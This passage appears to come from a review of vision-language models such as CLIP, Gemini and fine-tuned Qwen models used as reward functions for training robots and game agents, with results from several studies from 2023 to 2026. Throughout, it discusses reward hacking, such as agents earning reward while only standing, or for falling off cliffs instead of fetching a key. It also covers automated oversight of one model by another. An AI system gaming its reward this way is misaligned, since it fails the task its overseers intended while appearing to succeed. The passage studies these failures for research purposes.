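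If CLIP barely distinguishes these poses from standing, that would explain the poor results at high α. The direction between the two prompts may then mostly reflect standing up, which the baseline prompt doesn't mention, and a stronger projection would reward standing more and arm position less. A baseline of "a humanoid robot standing up" would have isolated the arm position better, but the researchers list the same baseline for every humanoid task.

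The abstract says that a baseline prompt can improve performance. For the humanoid, the evidence is that the reward model matched labelled pictures better with the prompt. The study does not show that the prompt improved any humanoid policy.

### Reward hacking and the authors' own limits

Lindner and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of reward hacking. In preliminary experiments, they saw what looked like reward hacking with smaller CLIP models, but it disappeared entirely with larger ones. They give no details or counts, and they describe how robust such reward models are when agents are trained against them as the first major open question.

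The amount of reward hacking also depends on what counts as reward hacking. The researchers attribute the robot's failure to cross its arms to the limits of CLIP's abilities. But if CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, an agent that just stands there gets nearly the full reward while failing the task. That is reward hacking, even though the robot does nothing strange. Publishing the CLIP rewards of the failed policies next to those of correctly posed robots would have shown which failures were of this kind.

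Rocamonde and colleagues expect better models to fix the failures they saw, but they name two problems that will remain. A sentence may not contain enough information about what the user wants, and the model may generalise badly from the sentence to the pictures it scores. Both risks grow as tasks become more complex. A sentence about tidying a kitchen, for example, leaves out far more of what could go wrong than "a humanoid robot kneeling" does. For complex tasks they suggest specifying the reward in several steps, for example with a model that can discuss the task with the user. They also consider it crucial to monitor the trained agents independently, since the model that supplied the reward would miss the same mistakes when checking the result.

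The researchers are also interested in the method for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend and increasingly uses one AI model to supervise another. Lindner and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback to another language model according to a short list of written principles. Most such work involves only text. Training a humanoid with CLIP has the same basic structure, with a pretrained model judging a learning one, but anyone can see from a video whether the robot is kneeling. The researchers call the set-up a toy model of such oversight and say they don't propose it alone as a way to align powerful AI systems. If it produced agents that pursue the wrong goal, they would want to use those agents as test cases for more sophisticated methods.

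## December 2023 to 2026: tests by other groups and later reward models

Rocamonde and colleagues had tested their prediction about model size on a single pose. Two months later, a team at Google DeepMind reported the same trend on a much wider range of tasks. Other groups then tried CLIP's scores on robot arms, games and a second humanoid, and got weaker results.

### Yes-or-no rewards from CLIP

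Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP without fine-tuning in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent had to find an object, lift it or put it next to another. On an emulated Android phone, it had to open a named app. Each agent learned to follow many instructions, whereas FAR AI's 2023 humanoid needed a new policy for every sentence.

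The team also changed how the score becomes a reward. Their program compares the goal with descriptions of other tasks in the same environment:

p = exp(s·g / τ) / (sum of exp(s·gᵢ / τ) over all the descriptions, including the goal)

As before, s is the image embedding and g is the goal embedding. τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. If p is above a chosen threshold, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent gets 0.

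Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.28 to a single alternative, with τ = 0.01. Then p is about 0.88. If better lighting raises both similarities by 0.05, p stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between them. The alternative descriptions serve much the same purpose as a baseline prompt, which this method doesn't have, but someone has to list other tasks that are possible in the environment.

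Among models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at rewarding real successes without rewarding failures. Agents trained with them also did better on the true reward, including for instructions they had not practised. This is broader evidence than the kneeling experiment, and the simulator, rather than one of the authors, checked success. However, the models used two types of image encoder, so size was again not the only difference.

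Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that they never saw the true reward fall while CLIP's reward kept rising. However, a gap between the two rewards persisted. Their test would detect an agent that got worse at the task by optimizing CLIP's reward, but not one that received some undeserved reward throughout training.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". The researchers suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and rarely give commands.

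### Reruns on robot arms and another humanoid

In the next test, *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared its own method with plain CLIP similarity, without a baseline prompt, on seven simulated tasks. CLIP solved only CartPole, for which Wang and colleagues had copied the 2023 prompt. It failed at three tasks with soft materials or liquid (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water). It also failed at three robot-arm tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), even though Wang and colleagues had made the arm invisible in the pictures so that the objects were easier to see. They don't specify the size of the CLIP model, so the result is hard to use as evidence about scale.

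Wang and colleagues may also have underestimated CLIP. For *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the CLIP reward on the three robot-arm tasks, using Wang and colleagues' code and prompts, and got better results than Wang and colleagues had reported. Luu, Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. CLIP's success rates still fluctuated throughout training, and their own method did better.

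Luo, He and colleagues (2024) came closest to retesting the 2023 poses in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*. They trained a different simulated humanoid with rewards from ViT-bigG-14, the CLIP model that had succeeded at kneeling, and do not describe a baseline prompt. They compared this approach with their own method, TADPoLe, which gets its reward from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by removing noise.

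TADPoLe adds random noise e to a rendered frame. Stable Diffusion then predicts that noise twice, once without the prompt (e₀) and once with it (e₁). The reward combines two quantities:

- ‖e₁ − e₀‖², which measures how much the prompt changes the prediction
- ‖e₀ − e‖² − ‖e₁ − e‖², which measures how much closer the prompt brings the prediction to the real noise

The idea is that a prompt about kneeling helps more if the noisy picture does show someone kneeling.

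For standing, the simulator has its own reward. For the other poses, 25 people recruited online watched a video of each policy and said whether it matched the prompt:

| Prompt | Measure | CLIP | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person standing" | True reward | 247 | 254 |
| "a person in lotus position" | Raters who accepted it | 52% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | Raters who accepted it | 64% | 84% |
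| "a person kneeling" | Raters who accepted it | 48% | 64% |

An agent trained on the true standing reward scored 288, so CLIP came fairly close. Luo and colleagues count a pose as a success if most raters accept it. By this measure, CLIP succeeded at the lotus position (13 of 25 raters, or 52%) and failed at kneeling (12 of 25, or 48%), a difference of one rater.

These figures are far below the perfect scores of 2023, but Luo and colleagues used a different body, different prompts, a different learning algorithm and 2 million training steps instead of 10 million. They also showed raters the policy from the end of training, whereas the 2023 team had picked the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four runs. The retest therefore doesn't refute the kneeling result, but it does suggest that a user who moves the method to a new humanoid can't count on the same success. On a simulated dog,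 only 16% of raters accepted CLIP's policy as "a dog standing", compared with 84% for TADPoLe's.

Luo and colleagues also tried ten robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs for each. CLIP averaged 25.0% success and TADPoLe 50.6%. CLIP's results varied greatly between runs. For opening a drawer, its mean success rate was 10% with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is what one perfect run and nine complete failures would give. Picking the best of several runs, as in 2023, can hide this unreliability.

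### When a reward is worse than none

In the robot-arm experiments, agents also received a reward from the simulator whenever they succeeded. An appendix reports that agents given only this reward had an average success rate of about 61% on the same ten tasks, higher than when either text-based reward was added. On the window-closing task, adding CLIP's reward cut the success rate from 93% to 0%.

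To explain failures of this kind, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positive rewards, which an agent gets for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the task, do more harm than missed rewards.

A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 per step but takes 50 steps to reach, while a useless spot nearby gives 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying at the useless spot forever is worth 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. Going to the goal and staying there is worth 0.95⁵⁰ × 1 / 0.05, or about 1.5, so the agent learns to stay at the useless spot. If instead the useless spot gives no reward but the reward model misses half of the successes at the goal, going to the goal is worth about 0.8, which is still the best option.

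Huang and colleagues proved that rewards that overestimate progress raise the upper limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one, while missed rewards leave that limit unchanged. They also tested artificial errors and found that removing some of the correct rewards hurt the agents less than keeping them all and adding small one-off rewards in the wrong places.

Their main experiments used three games in which success is rare and requires many steps: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game; Minigrid, a navigation task on a grid; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. An expert had broken each game into a list of instructions. The reward models were CLIP-type models fine-tuned on expert play, and their rewards were added to the game's own. One model took only the current frame as input, as in 2023, and the other took a sequence of recent behaviour. For comparison, another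 agent got a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, recent behaviour | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with the two fine-tuned models performed on average 49% and 41% worse than the curiosity-driven agent, and also worse than agents with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent should fetch a key, the reward model rewarded it for falling off cliffs.

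The models also gave high scores to pairs that the researchers had deliberately mismatched, such as by putting "do not" in front of an instruction or two actions in the wrong order. But in Minigrid the models often missed real successes, perhaps because its abstract shapes look unlike the pictures they were trained on.

The proposed remedy is to reward the agent only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a threshold set from known correct examples. The program then subtracts from that reward the share of recent steps on which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If that share is 40%, the reward drops from 1 to 0.6, so an instruction that is classified as fulfilled all the time earns very little.

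With both this change and the curiosity reward, the current-frame model scored 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly above curiosity alone, and 57.7 in Minigrid, clearly above it. In Crafter it scored only 11.0, still far below the 19.7 for curiosity alone. The change reduces the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't correct the model's errors.

These games are a harsher test than kneeling because the agent has to follow a long list of instructions, and a false reward early on can keep it from reaching the later ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks may exaggerate the harm from false rewards. For a single pose that the agent can reach quickly, a few false rewards may matter little as long as the correct pose gets a higher reward.

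### Asking a model for its judgement

CLIP can only produce a similarity score, while newer VLMs such as Gemini and GPT-4V can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Wang and colleagues used this ability to replace the human judge in the 2017 comparison method.

While the agent practises, their program stores pictures of what happens. At regular intervals it draws random pairs and prompts the VLM to describe each picture and say whether one achieves the goal better. A second prompt includes the VLM's answer and tells it to choose the first picture, the second picture or no clear difference. The program discards the unclear pairs and fits a small reward model to the rest, using the same formula as for human comparisons. The agent then trains on this reward model, which needs much less computation than the VLM.

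On six of the seven tasks, the resulting agents matched or outperformed agents trained on comparisons made with the true reward. The method needs many queries, up to 20,000 for each robot-arm task.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the VLM to score single pictures from 0 to 1, which worked less well. For the drawer task, most scores were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 even while an expert was opening the drawer. Comparing two pictures can show which of two poor attempts is closer to the goal, so the agent can start learning early on. The VLM's comparisons were most reliable when one picture showed much more progress than the other.

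Luu and colleagues returned to judging one attempt at a time, but with a few verbal ratings such as "bad", "average" and "good". This avoids discarding unclear pairs, but because almost every attempt is bad early in training, the reward model can do well by always predicting "bad". To prevent this, they included examples of each rating in every training batch. They also used a training objective that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Their method beat the comparison method and CLIP in six of seven groups of tasks. On a real robot arm, a policy trained with these ratings opened a drawer in 60% of trials, compared with 37% for one trained only on a reward for success.

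The two results on scoring single attempts conflict less than they appear to, because Luu and colleagues used a newer version of Gemini and a coarser scale. A scale with four ratings worked worse than one with two or three.

### Movement and the order of actions

Rocamonde and colleagues had suggested using a video encoder for tasks defined by movement, and Luo and colleagues tried one, ViCLIP, on walking. The humanoid trained with ViCLIP scored 26 on the true reward, compared with 146 for a video version of TADPoLe and 275 for an agent trained on the true reward. It took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture. A larger video model might do better, since ViCLIP was built from ViT-L-14, a size that had failed even at kneeling in 2023.

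David Lindner, who had led the 2023 project, also worked on *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024), which studied the problem without training any agents. The dataset contains more than 4,000 videos of household tasks and Minecraft, each with a description of one to eight actions. A model had to match each video to the right description. In the hardest sets, the descriptions contained the same actions in different orders, such as picking up a fork from the sink before or after turning on the water.

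All the models were good at recognising objects. CLIP and ViCLIP had more trouble recognising properties, such as whether a drawer was open, and judging whether an action had been done correctly. Both scored barely higher on the order of actions than they would have by always giving the most common answer. This was inevitable for CLIP, because Wybitul and colleagues averaged its embeddings of 32 frames, and the average is the same whatever order the frames are in. ViCLIP receives its eight frames as a video, so averaging can't explain its low score. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading VLM at the time, did better, but its score on sequences of eight actions was about half its score on the shortest ones.

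### Robot reward models in 2026

Later VLMs were much more capable. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 videos of real robots. Given an instruction and a video, each model had to rate the outcome from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The researchers scored each model by the average distance between its ratings and human-verified ones, so lower scores are better. They also fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, on about 45,000 rated examples to produce RoboReward 4B and 8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

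| Model | Error, all videos | Error, RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger model did better both before and after fine-tuning, as the 2023 prediction implies. Across all the models tested, however, size predicted performance poorly. GPT-5 mini beat the full GPT-5, and the fine-tuned 8B model beat every general-purpose model. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how well the models available at the end of 2026 would do.

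The researchers created many of the failures in the full benchmark by taking videos of successful attempts and either changing the instruction or cutting off the ending. The RoboArena videos in the second column show robots' actual successes and failures, with progress scores from people. On those videos, Qwen3-VL 8B did better than GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini even without fine-tuning.

The artificial failures were nevertheless essential for training. Without them, fine-tuning raised the 4B model's error from 1.032 to 1.450. Most of the remaining examples were successes, which teach a model little about when to withhold a reward.

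Lee and colleagues then used the models to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations, and the reward came only at the end of each attempt. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
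| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B had been trained on other robot tasks but not on these two, so the user needed no new labels. The human reward still worked better, by five successes in 20 trials for the toy monkey but only two for the drawer. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports testing reward models on recorded videos first, as the 2023 team did with labelled pictures, although an agent can still exploit a single error in an accurate model.

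A month later, in *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) still found a general-purpose model too unreliable to use without fine-tuning. To identify successful attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B on real robot attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. They counted an attempt as successful only if the probability the model gave to the answer "yes" was above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects some real successes but accepts fewer false ones, the same trade-off that Huang and colleagues had recommended.

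Most of the attempts the reward model judged were videos, generated by a second model, of what the robot would do. The robot's policy learned to imitate the attempts that passed, which raised its success rate by 11.6 percentage points. The generated videos also introduced a new source of false positives, because a reward model can correctly judge that a video shows success when the real robot would have failed. When Guo and colleagues trained the video model only on expert demonstrations, its videos showed success in 11 of 20 cases where the real robot had failed. After they added the robot's own attempts, including its failures, that fell to 1 in 20.
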